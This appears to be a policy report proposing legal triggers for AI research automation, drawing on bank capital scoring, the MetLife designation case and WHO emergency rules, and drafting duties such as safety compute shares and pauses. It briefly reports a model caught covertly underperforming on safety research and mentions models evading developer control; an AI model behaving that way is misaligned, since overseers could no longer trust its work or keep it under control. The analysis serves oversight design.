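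The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do and deliberately excludes how likely the bank is to fail. Supervisors can override the score only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while foreign authorities need a stronger case to raise it. This is a sensible precaution against governments favouring their own banks, and they may well favour their own AI companies too.

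Raising a bank's requirement takes two years from the date of the data. Most banks on the 2025 list reported their position as of 31 December 2024. Supervisors checked the data from June to August 2025, and the Basel Committee (2025) approved the results on 2 October. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) followed in November. Any increase in a bank's requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, but decreases normally apply at once.

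### Judging other financial companies

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, set up by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, brings together the main US financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary. It can designate an insurer, fund manager or other non-bank financial company if the company's financial distress or its activities could threaten US financial stability. The council's guidance treats these as two separate legal standards, neither of which includes a numerical threshold (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2023). The Federal Reserve supervises designated companies and sets stricter standards for them.

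Under the 2023 guidance, the Council first evaluates a company using public information and regulators' data, then examines it more closely using information from the company itself. A proposed designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary. The company then has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which the Council must schedule within another 30 days. After the hearing, the Council has 60 days to take a final vote, which requires the same majority. In an emergency, the Council can designate a company first and hear its objections afterwards. A research automation trigger might impose provisional duties in much the same way.

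A designated company has 30 days to sue. The insurer MetLife did so on 13 January 2015, a few weeks after its designation, and won on 30 March 2016, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. One of Judge Rosemary Collyer's two grounds, as Courthouse News reported, was that the Council had departed from two of its own standards. In its 2012 guidance, the Council had committed to assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and considered only what would follow. It had also defined a threat as damage severe enough to hurt the wider economy, but did not estimate how large the losses from a MetLife failure would be.

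The second ground was that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) explains that the judge relied on a recent Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their actions. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* summarises the reasoning as being that the Council couldn't know whether it was doing more harm than good without considering those costs.

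The Council lost because of how it had reasoned; the court did not find that MetLife was safe. The ruling came after 442 days of litigation, longer than the year allowed for an appeal in even the slower timetable for a research automation trigger. The government appealed but settled in January 2018 under a new administration, according to the encyclopaedia entry *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

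The Council made a legal mistake by leaving out the likelihood of failure. The Basel Committee also leaves it out every year, but announces this in advance in its rules. If an AI regulator said in its guidance that it would consider how well a developer supervises its AI agents, and then designated a developer based on the pace of research alone, the developer could use MetLife's argument.

The Council designated four companies in all, and by October 2018 none of them was still designated. GE Capital got its designation removed by selling more than half of its assets, so designation can change what a company does. But the Council's approach has also changed with each administration. In 2019, under President Trump, it adopted guidance that made designation a last resort. In 2023, under President Biden, it reversed the provisions that companies had found more favourable, as Venable's *Tinker,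 Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023) describes.

On 25 March 2026, the Council voted unanimously to propose largely restoring the 2019 guidance, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026). Under the proposal, the Council would first try to address risky activities across the whole industry, and designate a company only if that failed. It would also have to compare costs with benefits and assess how likely the company was to become distressed. In *Back to the Future* (2026), Debevoise expects this to "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the Council would also, for the first time, consider obstacles to economic growth when identifying risks to stability.

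CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of federal inspectors general, examined the Council's 2023 designation process. But the audit was published in July, four months after the Council had proposed to replace that process.

### Declaring a health emergency

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement among nearly all countries. They separate the duty to notify WHO of an event from the decision to declare an emergency. A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of four questions:

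1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

According to the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, a country must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype, without going through the questions. Countries must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. They have 24 hours from the assessment to notify WHO, under Article 6 of the amended text published by the Council of the European Union.

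An event notified to WHO becomes an emergency only if the Director-General declares it a "public health emergency of international concern". Before deciding, the Director-General consults the affected country and convenes an emergency committee of outside experts, which only advises. In July 2022, the Director-General declared an emergency over mpox although nine members of the committee opposed it and six were in favour. After a declaration, WHO issues temporary recommendations to countries, which are not binding and expire after three months unless renewed.

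Two well-known cases show where the time goes.

| | Ebola | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 23 March 2014 | 31 December 2019 |
| Committee first meets | 6 August 2014 | 22 January 2020 |
| Emergency declared | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
| Days from report to first meeting | 136 | 22 |
| Days from report to declaration | 138 | 30 |

Guinea had 49 Ebola cases when it notified WHO of the outbreak, and West Africa had more than 1,700 by the time of the declaration. The experts reached a decision in two days, so nearly all of the delay came before WHO asked them. The outbreak had also started about three months before the notification. The 24-hour limit did not shorten that earlier delay, because it begins only when a country has assessed the event.

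According to the encyclopaedia entry *International Health Regulations*, seven major reports on Ebola blamed poor compliance with the regulations for much of the slow response. Governments may also hesitate to notify WHO if they expect other countries to react by restricting travel and trade.

With COVID-19, the committee met sooner but was almost evenly divided and had to meet again a week later. Its members complained that they could only say yes or no, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

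Countries amended the regulations in 2024 to add a level above the existing one. Since 19 September 2025, the Director-General has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as the new highest level of alert. The disease must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely across countries, exceeding what health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require a faster and better coordinated international response. Like Anthropic's threshold, this test can be met by what is expected as well as what has been observed. But a higher level would not have helped the committee in January 2020, when its members could not agree on the existing one.

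The new level took effect more than five and a half years after the COVID-19 declaration, and it still doesn't apply everywhere. The amendments are in force in 184 of 197 participating countries (WHO, *Update from the World Health Organization*). WHO (2024) set the starting date a year later for countries that had not accepted an earlier change to the procedure. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*, traces the amendments to an initiative by the United States, which nevertheless rejected them in July 2025.

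### What an AI law could borrow

A score's main attraction is that a company can calculate it. The Basel Committee publishes the cut-offs and the sample totals, so a bank can estimate how much more capital it would need if it bought a competitor. An AI developer could also work out in advance whether giving its agents more computing power would bring new duties. The same information helps banks trim their figures at year-end, so a score for AI developers would need the averages and random checks already discussed.

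Legislators writing AI rules should not copy the way the Basel score compares each bank with the others. Total exposures in the sample grew by 69% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, so a bank with €2,000 billion of exposures on both dates would have seen its size score fall from 302 to 178. Relative scoring makes some sense for banks, because the score is meant to show which of them matter most. But if five AI developers all doubled their use of research agents, none of their relative scores would change, even though a trigger is meant to detect that kind of increase.

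Officials can use judgement to catch cases that a score would miss, such as a developer that has moved its agents to another company. The EU already lets officials designate AI models below its computing threshold. The Council's history suggests two precautions. First, legislators should put the most important parts of the test in the statute, because a new administration can rewrite guidance far more easily than a statute. Second, the regulator should estimate the cost of each duty before imposing it. That would take longer, but a court would probably ask for the estimate anyway if the duty cost hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter.

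The most useful idea in the health regulations is to keep notification separate from declaration. A developer could have to notify the regulator when it answered yes to at least two of four questions of its own:

1. Could its progress have reached twice the old pace?
2. Was the speed-up larger than it had forecast?
3. Have AI systems begun to make decisions that used to require a person's approval?
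4. Could other developers soon achieve the same?

Given Anthropic's private report of August 2026, the answer to the first question would have been yes, and one more yes would have required the company to notify the regulator.

A developer that notifies this way admits very little, so it would have less reason to resist notifying than to resist a finding that it had crossed a legal line. But this holds only if notifying itself has few consequences. If every notification led to a pause or a fall in the share price, developers would hesitate to notify, just as governments do when they fear trade restrictions. Keeping notifications confidential would help protect the share price, although a listed company may still have to tell its investors.

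The Ebola delay suggests two further rules. The law should set a deadline for the assessment as well as the notification, or a developer could postpone both by not doing the assessment. A notification should also automatically trigger a meeting of the experts within, say, ten days, without anyone having to decide that the matter is serious enough. Under such a rule, the Ebola committee would have met in early April 2014. It might not have recommended a declaration that early, but it would have had to give its reasons and could have set a date to reconsider.

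Graded levels lower the stakes of each decision. A bank whose score rises from 229 to 230 must hold another half a percentage point of capital. MetLife, by contrast, could only be left under ordinary insurance regulation or placed under Federal Reserve supervision, and it fought the decision for three years. Officials may also find it easier to act if the first step is small. The most useful level to add to an AI law is therefore a low one, which the regulator could use while the evidence is still in dispute.

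### Where the comparisons fail

Banks report under accounting rules that took decades to develop, auditors check their accounts, and a derivative's face value is written into its contract. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have not agreed on whose hours to count when they compare agents' work with people's. Even for banks, supervisors need about three months to check the data, and one bank's correction slightly changes every other bank's score. Any score for AI developers would probably be much worse in its first few years.

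Banking regulators can also study past failures, such as the large banks that collapsed or needed rescuing in 2008, and WHO can compare a new outbreak with many earlier ones. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so no past case can show whether the threshold should be 1.5x or 3x.

People outside the government that has to report an outbreak can also see it. Patients arrive at hospitals, doctors talk, and travellers carry the disease abroad. WHO's office in China learned of the first COVID-19 cases from a statement on the website of Wuhan's health authority rather than from a formal notification. The health regulations allow WHO to use such sources and ask the country to confirm them, and the country must give an initial reply within 24 hours. Outsiders see no such signs of research automation, so a notification duty for AI would depend far more on inspectors and whistleblowers than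 the health regulations do.

However, AI rules may be easier to enforce. WHO cannot fine a country that fails to notify it, but a national regulator could fine an AI company or restrict its operations. This advantage would largely disappear if the rules had to be international.

The comparison between banks and AI developers is weakest on speed. Only two of the 29 banks on the 2026 list had changed buckets since the year before, so a two-year delay between the date of the data and a new requirement taking effect does little harm. That delay would be far too long for AI developers.

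Epidemics change much faster than banks, but an epidemic doesn't shorten its own doubling time. Ebola cases doubled about every four weeks between March and August 2014, so each month of delay meant roughly one more doubling. Outbreaks tend to slow as people become immune or change their behaviour. AI development could instead speed up as systems improve their successors, so a procedure that was fast enough for the first designation could be too slow for the second.

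## Turning several measurements into one legal test

Indicators of research automation can conflict for the same company, as OpenAI's pretraining loss and capability scores did in 2026. A statute has to specify the legal consequences of mixed results. It also has to assign the burden of proof, which could decide many cases because the measurements are so uncertain.

METR's main benchmark estimate for Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9x, with an interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. If the legal threshold were 2x, a regulator could not prove a doubling with 95% confidence, or even show that one was more likely than not, since these figures imply a chance of about 38%. But if Anthropic had to prove with 95% confidence that it was below 2x, it would also fail, because the interval extends to 2.8x. With errors of this size, the regulator would need to measure about 2.5x to prove a doubling at that confidence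 level, and the company would need to measure about 1.5x to disprove one.

### Six forms of test

In formal hearings before US agencies, the side that wants an order normally has to prove its case, unless a statute provides otherwise. The table shows how this rule would apply to six forms of test.

| Form | Who must prove what | Likely dispute in court |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Regulator: the value passes the threshold | Whether the regulator measured it correctly |
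| Weighted score | Regulator: the total passes the threshold | Why each indicator has its weight |
| Any one of several conditions | Regulator: one condition holds | Whether that condition still indicates danger |
| Several conditions together | Regulator: every condition holds | The regulator's weakest evidence |
| Rebuttable presumption | Regulator: a simple fact. Company: the fact is misleading in its case | Whether the fact is good evidence, and whether the company had a fair chance to reply |
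| Expert judgement under a stated standard | Regulator: its reasons fit the evidence and the standard | Whether the regulator followed its own standard |

A threshold based on a single number is easiest to defend in court if the statute also fixes the method of measurement, because the judge then only has to check that the regulator followed the method. But a company can cross or avoid the threshold for reasons unrelated to automation.

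A weighted score uses more evidence but can hide what the individual indicators show. Suppose a score averages three indicators, each measured as a percentage of its own threshold. A company's time horizon is at 240% and its agents' share of research computing is at 20%. Its pace of progress hasn't changed, which counts as 50% because the threshold is a doubling. The average is 103%, so the obligations apply even though the company has automated little of its research and is progressing no faster. Capping each indicator at 150% would reduce the average to 73%. The company could also challenge the equal weights, and the regulator would have no past cases to justify them.

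If meeting any one condition triggers the obligations, the company has to defeat every condition the regulator relies on. If all the conditions must be met, the company has to defeat only one, and will probably choose the one it can most easily influence.

A rebuttable presumption would put the burden on the company, which has the evidence. The EU's AI Act already uses one. US courts generally accept a presumption if the proven fact is rationally connected to the presumed one and the company has a real chance to rebut it. Evidence that research agents use a high share of the company's computing power would probably meet this test, but a high share of AI-written code might not, because it is weak evidence of faster research.

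Expert judgement can take account of evidence that legislators did not foresee. Its main legal risk, as the MetLife case shows, is that a court may overturn a decision because the agency departed from its own standard. The wording of the statute also matters, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges should decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency. Congress should therefore give the regulator explicit power to define terms such as "research agent".

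### How often each test would be wrong

Suppose that one in ten assessments concerns a company that has really crossed the line. A test catches 80% of crossings and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. If *p* is the share of assessments with a real crossing, *s* the share of crossings the test catches and *f* the rate of false alarms, the chance that a positive result is right is

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

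The probability that a positive result is correct is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. The test is fairly accurate, but slightly more than half of its positive results are wrong, because there are nine times as many companies that could produce a false alarm as companies that could produce a correct positive.

The next table applies this test, and combinations of independent tests that are equally accurate, to 1,000 assessments.

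| Rule | Crossings caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 | Chance that a positive is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Both of two tests | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Either of two tests | 96 | 171 | 36% |
| At least two of three tests | 90 | 25 | 78% |

Requiring two measurements to both be positive makes a finding much more reliable but misses more than a third of crossings. Accepting a positive from either one catches nearly all crossings, but almost two in three positive findings are false. Requiring two positives out of three measurements is a good compromise because it catches more crossings than a single measurement and gives fewer than a third as many false alarms.

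The results depend heavily on how many of the assessed companies have crossed the line. With the single test, a positive result would be correct 89% of the time if half of them had, but only 7% of the time if one in a hundred had. A law can improve its test without any drawback by applying it only to developers whose models are near the frontier.

### Why one company's indicators share their errors

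These combined figures are correct only if the tests make their mistakes independently. Among companies that haven't crossed the line, a false alarm on one test must not make a false alarm on another more likely. Indicators from the same company don't meet this condition.

A new reinforcement learning method can raise both a model's time horizon and its capability index. Training on tasks that resemble the tests can also raise both, and a weak scaffold can lower both. The capability index and the computing power needed for a fixed score use the same benchmark results. Survey results and code counts both rise when staff become keener on AI tools, whether or not the tools help. The company also keeps the logs and decides which work counts as research, so one questionable definition can affect several figures.

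Suppose half the time, the second test repeats the first test's result, right or wrong. Requiring both to be positive then catches 72 crossings and gives about 50 false alarms, so two positives are right only 59% of the time instead of 88%. If a regulator told a court that two positives made a crossing 88% likely, the company's statistician could easily show the figure was too high.

Nobody knows how strongly errors in the real indicators are correlated, and there are too few frontier developers to find out soon. Legislators can at least choose indicators with different weaknesses. Chip logs don't depend on a model's test results, and an outside evaluator can run secret tasks without relying on the company's own reports.

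### Schemes with several levels

Some proposals sort AI systems or companies into levels instead of setting a single threshold. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) has two thresholds. A company reaches the first when its AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, and the second when they could rapidly improve AI systems to catastrophic capabilities on their own. METR's estimate for Anthropic is good evidence that a company has reached the first. Evidence for the second would have to come from something like a trial in which agents produced several generations of better models without help. The paper gives no metric for the second threshold, and presents both as aids to communication rather than triggers for action.

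The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, considers self-improvement recursive only if the improved system makes further improvements. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* looks for the point at which routine development becomes recursive self-improvement. The Institute says there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

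By this definition, a model that speeds up training code is doing routine work unless the gain helps a later model find further gains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the similar point that greater AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of this kind.

A controlled experiment could supply better evidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which concerns systems such as robots, grades evidence of self-improvement from L0 to L3. At L0, a system adapts during a single task. At L1, it keeps the gain for later tasks. At L2, it has changed how it improves, and later updates follow the changed process. L3 requires proof that the changed process works better than the old one under controlled conditions. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each version of the improving system the same starting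 point and budget.

An AI company could test fairly cheaply whether its AI has become better at improving AI. It could give last year's research agents and this year's agents 10,000 chip-hours each to improve the same small model. If the old agents cut the model's loss by 2% and the new ones by 5%, the company's AI has become better at this work. If they do equally well, the company's faster progress probably has another cause. However, the result might not carry over to large models.

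Two Chinese proposals from 2026 each have five levels. The first is a plan for regulation, with stricter rules at each level. It comes from a column in the Economic Observer and appears in Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026). The second, "The Last AI Built by Humans", is a research roadmap by 35 researchers, described in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The table adds the records that could be used to place a company at each level.

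| Level | Regulatory plan, July | Records that would show it | Research roadmap, September | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI gives ordinary research help | Staff specify each step | AI carries out upgrades that people designed | Human design documents from before the work began |
| 2 | AI optimises towards a fixed goal | People wrote the goal and the scoring | AI finds weaknesses and chooses fixes | Agents' own diagnoses and plans |
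| 3 | AI proposes hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Experiment requests that began with agents | AI decides what to learn next | Agents' choices of training data |
| 4 | AI does most of the research process | Task records across all stages of research | AI turns feedback from use into lasting changes | Updates to deployed systems that agents began |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | Several rounds of better models with less and less human work | AI redesigns the improvement process | Later rounds that use the agents' new process |

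Real cases don't always fit a single level. In one experiment by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 improved the safety behaviour of an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. According to Huxiu's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours, and its result almost matched the finished model's score on a fixed evaluation. The fixed evaluation suggests level 2 of the regulatory plan, but Sonnet 5 also proposed the approaches, which suggests level 3.

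Anthropic and Google could each be above or below level 4, depending on what the regulator counts as AI doing the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development but at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of it. At Google, AI writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of code submissions involve very little human interaction, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026).

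The roadmap has a bigger problem as a legal scale, because it measures who controls the improvement process, not how fast or how far AI improves. It places 5.9% of 491 existing papers at level 5. A law that reserved its strictest duties for level 5 might therefore apply them to about 29 research projects, many of them possibly small, but not to a company that had doubled its pace at level 3. The regulatory plan is closer to what a law needs, but a regulator would still have to put numbers on phrases such as "most of the research process".

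### A draft test

A workable test could combine a presumption with expert judgement. It would apply only to large developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) also suggested that the US government consider using scale to decide who must report and accept outside oversight, and capability to decide who needs stronger security.

The statute would set this standard: a developer crosses the line when its AI progress runs at least 1.5 times as fast as in 2024 and AI systems account for most of the increase. The regulator would presume a crossing if at least two of three conditions held in a quarter:

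1. Agents used at least 25% of the developer's research computing, averaged over every day of the quarter.
2. The developer's best internal system had a 50% time horizon of at least 80 hours on secret tasks run by an outside evaluator.
3. The developer's capability index was rising at least 1.5 times as fast as in 2024.

The last two conditions would use the central estimate, with every system in the comparison tested under the same setup. The developer would have 30 days to show that it probably didn't meet the standard, and a panel of independent experts would decide. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the presumption would stand.

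The numbers are only illustrations, but the structure has two advantages. The index needs about nine months to show a faster trend, and the first two conditions can be met sooner. The panel can also correct many of the false alarms.

Suppose that half the time, all three indicators give the same result because they share their errors. In 1,000 assessments, the presumption would catch about 85 of 100 crossings and raise 58 false alarms, so it would be right about 60% of the time. If the panel then cleared 80% of the wrongly presumed companies and mistakenly cleared 10% of the others, 76 real crossings and 12 false ones would remain. About 87% of the remaining findings would be correct, nearly the same share as with two independent positives, and more crossings would be caught than under that rule. These rates for the panel are assumptions, and a panel that relied on the same flawed records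 would do worse.

### Applying it to a developer

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on research computing in a quarter, including $620 million on agents.

| Condition | Result | Holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of research computing | 31% | Yes |
| Time horizon | 70 hours (interval 35 to 190) | No |
| Pace of the capability index | 1.7x (interval 1.3x to 2.3x) | Yes |

Two conditions hold, so the regulator presumes the threshold has been crossed. The test gives a clear answer on the time horizon even though the true figure could easily be above 80 hours. The rule is useful in court because it specifies which number to use, but it doesn't make the measurement more certain.

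The developer first objects that $180 million of the agents' work was on a coding tool it sells to customers. Without that work, agents would account for $440 million out of $1.82 billion, or 24%, and the presumption would fail. The law has to define which work counts, because the chip logs can't settle this dispute. If it counts work on any tool that research staff regularly use, only work on features built solely for customers would be excluded. If that work cost $60 million, the agents' share would be 29%, and the presumption would stand.

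The developer then accepts that its progress has sped up but attributes this to more chips and a new reinforcement learning method. Its records show that computing power grew no faster than in 2024, which mostly rules out chips as the cause. Its pretraining loss has also been falling faster, so reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation. In a controlled comparison, its new agents improved a small model 2.5 times as much as last year's agents did.

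The panel still has to judge whether AI accounts for most of the increase. People invented the new method, but agents ran most of the experiments that made it work. If the panel's estimates of AI's share are spread evenly from 35% to 65%, the developer loses, because it has the burden of proof and hasn't shown that AI's share was probably half or less. If the regulator had the burden, the developer would win on the same evidence. A court would probably check whether the panel considered the evidence and gave reasons, rather than make its own estimate.

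Other cases would need much less judgement. If agents used 45% of the computing, the time horizon was 200 hours and the index was rising at three times its old pace, the developer could dispute little except the cause. The regulator wouldn't need a panel if agents used 10% and the other two figures were also well below their thresholds.

### Keeping the definitions current

The test should refer to AI systems, including their scaffolds (the software around the model), rather than to models alone. Huxiu's article on the current state of self-improvement reports that a project called ELITE raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, from 60.0% to 85.6% by improving the scaffold without changing the model. A law that required a new test only for each new model would not have required one after this gain.

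When the evaluator runs out of long tasks and needs a new set, it should test several existing systems on both sets. If systems with a time horizon of 80 hours on the old tasks reach 100 hours on the new ones, an 80-hour threshold should rise to 100 hours. Otherwise, changing the tasks could bring a company under the law or release it even though its systems hadn't changed.

If every developer has passed a threshold, the indicator may no longer measure anything useful, or every developer may have automated its research. The regulator should therefore not raise the threshold for that reason alone. Before replacing an indicator, the regulator should have to show that it no longer tracks the statutory standard, for example because agents now use 40% of research computing even at companies whose progress has not sped up.

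Congress could fix the standard and the 2024 baseline in the statute and let the regulator revise the three conditions once a year, after public comment. Each revision would apply only to later quarters, and the regulator would give assessors with access to the confidential data every developer's status under both the old and new definitions. Each case would continue under the definitions in force when it began, so a developer couldn't escape a finding by prolonging the case until the definitions changed.

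## Which duties the trigger could carry

A regulator that finds a developer has probably automated its research could require anything from an extra quarterly report to a halt. The regulator should be more certain before imposing duties that are more burdensome or harder to reverse. The draft test has three degrees of certainty: the developer cannot rule out a crossing, two of three indicators create a presumption that would be right about 60% of the time, or an expert panel confirms a crossing and is right about 87% of the time.

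### Matching each duty to the evidence

The rule for provisional duties applies to the others too. If a duty costs *C* and brings a benefit *B* when the developer has crossed the line, the regulator must be at least *C*/*B* certain that the line has been crossed before imposing the duty. A false alarm wastes *C*, and a miss loses *B* − *C*. Nobody has measured these benefits, so the ratios in the table are only illustrative.

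| Duty | Loss after a false alarm | Assumed *B*/*C* | Certainty needed | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff time | 50 | 2% | The developer no longer trains frontier models |
| Outside access | Staff time, some risk of leaks | 20 | 5% | The developer can rule out a crossing for a year |
| Stronger security | Money and convenience | 10 | 10% | Public models match the ones it protects |
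| Safety allocation | Some capabilities research | 4 | 25% | A year below the threshold, or assessors accept the safeguards |
| Waiting period | Weeks of use of a new model | 3 | 33% | The set number of days passes and tests find no serious problem |
| Limit on pace | Part of a lead over rivals | 2 | 50% | Assessors accept a safety case for faster progress |
| Halt | Most of a lead, and sales of new models | 1.25 | 80% | A fixed date, unless the regulator proves the danger again |

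Reporting, outside access and stronger security could begin as soon as a developer can't rule out a crossing. They also meet one of the Institute for Progress's criteria for policies to adopt now, which is that they should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research turns out to be harmless. Stronger security, for example, would help either way, because a stolen model can do damage however its developer built it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems while preparing its next model.

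A presumption would be enough to trigger a safety allocation or a waiting period. On these figures it would also be enough for a limit on pace, but the regulator should usually wait for the panel's decision before imposing one, because it could get that decision within weeks and can't restore a lead that the limit causes a developer to lose.

The certainty a regulator needs before ordering a halt depends on how often a halt would prevent a catastrophe, which the trigger doesn't measure. Suppose a catastrophe would do 500 times as much harm as a halt, and a halt would prevent a catastrophe in one of every 400 crossings. The expected benefit of a halt after a crossing is then 1.25 times its harm, so the regulator must be at least 80% certain that the threshold has been crossed. If a halt would prevent a catastrophe in one of every 40 crossings, 8% certainty is enough. At one in 1,000, even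 complete certainty can't justify a halt. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's threshold but still rated their risk of catastrophe as low. A halt should therefore require separate evidence of danger, such as models that evade their developer's control.

### Reserving computing power for safety research

The best-known promise to reserve computing power for safety research reportedly wasn't kept. In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly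 refused its requests for chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount set aside would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the company grew, because the amount was fixed. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of today's total is about 7% of the total in a year, 2% in two years and less than 1% in three. OpenAI also published no schedule, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was falling behind. A statute should require a share of each quarter's computing use and name someone to check it.

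It also has to specify which total the share is taken from. Suppose the developer that spends $2.5 billion a quarter on research computing spends another $3.5 billion on serving customers. A fifth of its research computing is $500 million, but a fifth of all its computing is $1.2 billion, nearly half the research budget. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that at least 25% of all computing go to safety and at least 70% to customers, which would leave at most 5% for improving models.

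Spending is easier to audit than computing power, but it can rise without more research if the company pays its safety staff more or charges them a higher internal price for chips. The share of staff working on safety is easy to count. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. But staff can't run large experiments without chips, as OpenAI's team found.

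The share of staff working on safety also becomes a less useful measure of safety effort as agents take over the work. Suppose a developer has 500 researchers, 100 of them in safety, and its agents add 3.1 workdays for every human workday, the ratio OpenAI reported in August. If all the agents work on capabilities, safety gets 20% of the staff but about 5% of the workdays.

Computing power is the best choice for these reasons, as long as it includes the chips that run agents. The law should also entitle safety teams to the same models and chips as everyone else, or a developer could give them its oldest hardware and weakest agents. Even then, safety teams might get less work out of the same computing power, since OpenAI has caught a model covertly underperforming on safety research.

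### How a developer could relabel its way to 20%

Suppose the developer spends $75 million a quarter on computing for what most outside experts would call safety research. In the first quarter after the law takes effect, it reports spending $500 million, though it has started no new projects.

| Work | $ million | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safety research | 75 | Safety | Safety |
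| Training models to follow instructions | 150 | Product | Alignment |
| Tests that every model needs before release | 125 | Quality control | Safety evaluation |
| Filters and monitoring for customers | 100 | Customer service | Safeguards |
| Making agents reliable on long tasks | 50 | Capabilities | Robustness |
| Total | 500 | | |

None of the new labels is absurd. A model that follows instructions is safer in some ways, and customers will also pay more for it. If the law made the developer recalculate earlier quarters with the new labels, the regulator would see that the share had been 20% all along. The regulator would still need grounds to reject the labels, because a company that had genuinely spent 20% on safety for years shouldn't have to double that share.

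The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, since most research will probably be a mixture and developers know far more about it than regulators do. It would make developers publish the results and code of everything they count towards the share of computing reserved for safety. A developer that used this computing for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

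In the example, the developer would probably publish its existing research and its test results, but not its methods for training models to follow instructions. It could then count $200 million, or 8%, and would have to find another $300 million of work to publish. But publishing the details of the filters could help people get around them, and researchers might avoid experiments on the company's real training code because that code would leak. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions that auditors approve. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capabilities progress gets published.

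Checking would be fairly simple. An inspector would compare the claimed total with the chip logs, pick some jobs at random and look for the resulting publications. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies used it all for capabilities, and rising to about 25% once the rules work. It would also let developers donate the computing to outside safety nonprofits, which would make relabelling much harder. Auditors could instead judge the purpose of each project and estimate how much it helps the company's models, but this would require the kind of judgement that publication is meant to avoid.

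The share should fall in steps when the developer drops below the threshold, so that safety projects don't lose all their chips in one day. It should also fall if safety teams leave much of their allotment idle.

### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei outlined a five-principle federal law in his second essay on pacing that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

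1. Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it in-house, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
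4. A "speed limit" would stop developers from immediately using a much better model to build the next one.
5. The government would pace the frontier, by limiting computing power for AI research or by blocking more capable models until safety and security catch up.

Amodei is open to both methods of pacing but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making safer models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). He suggests that new legislation could let CAISI decide when a pause is warranted.

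The speed limit is a waiting period. Amodei would set it at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency lengthen it substantially. It would apply to any frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", regardless of how much of its developer's research AI systems do. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment and says may grow longer, also applies to every model that advances the frontier.

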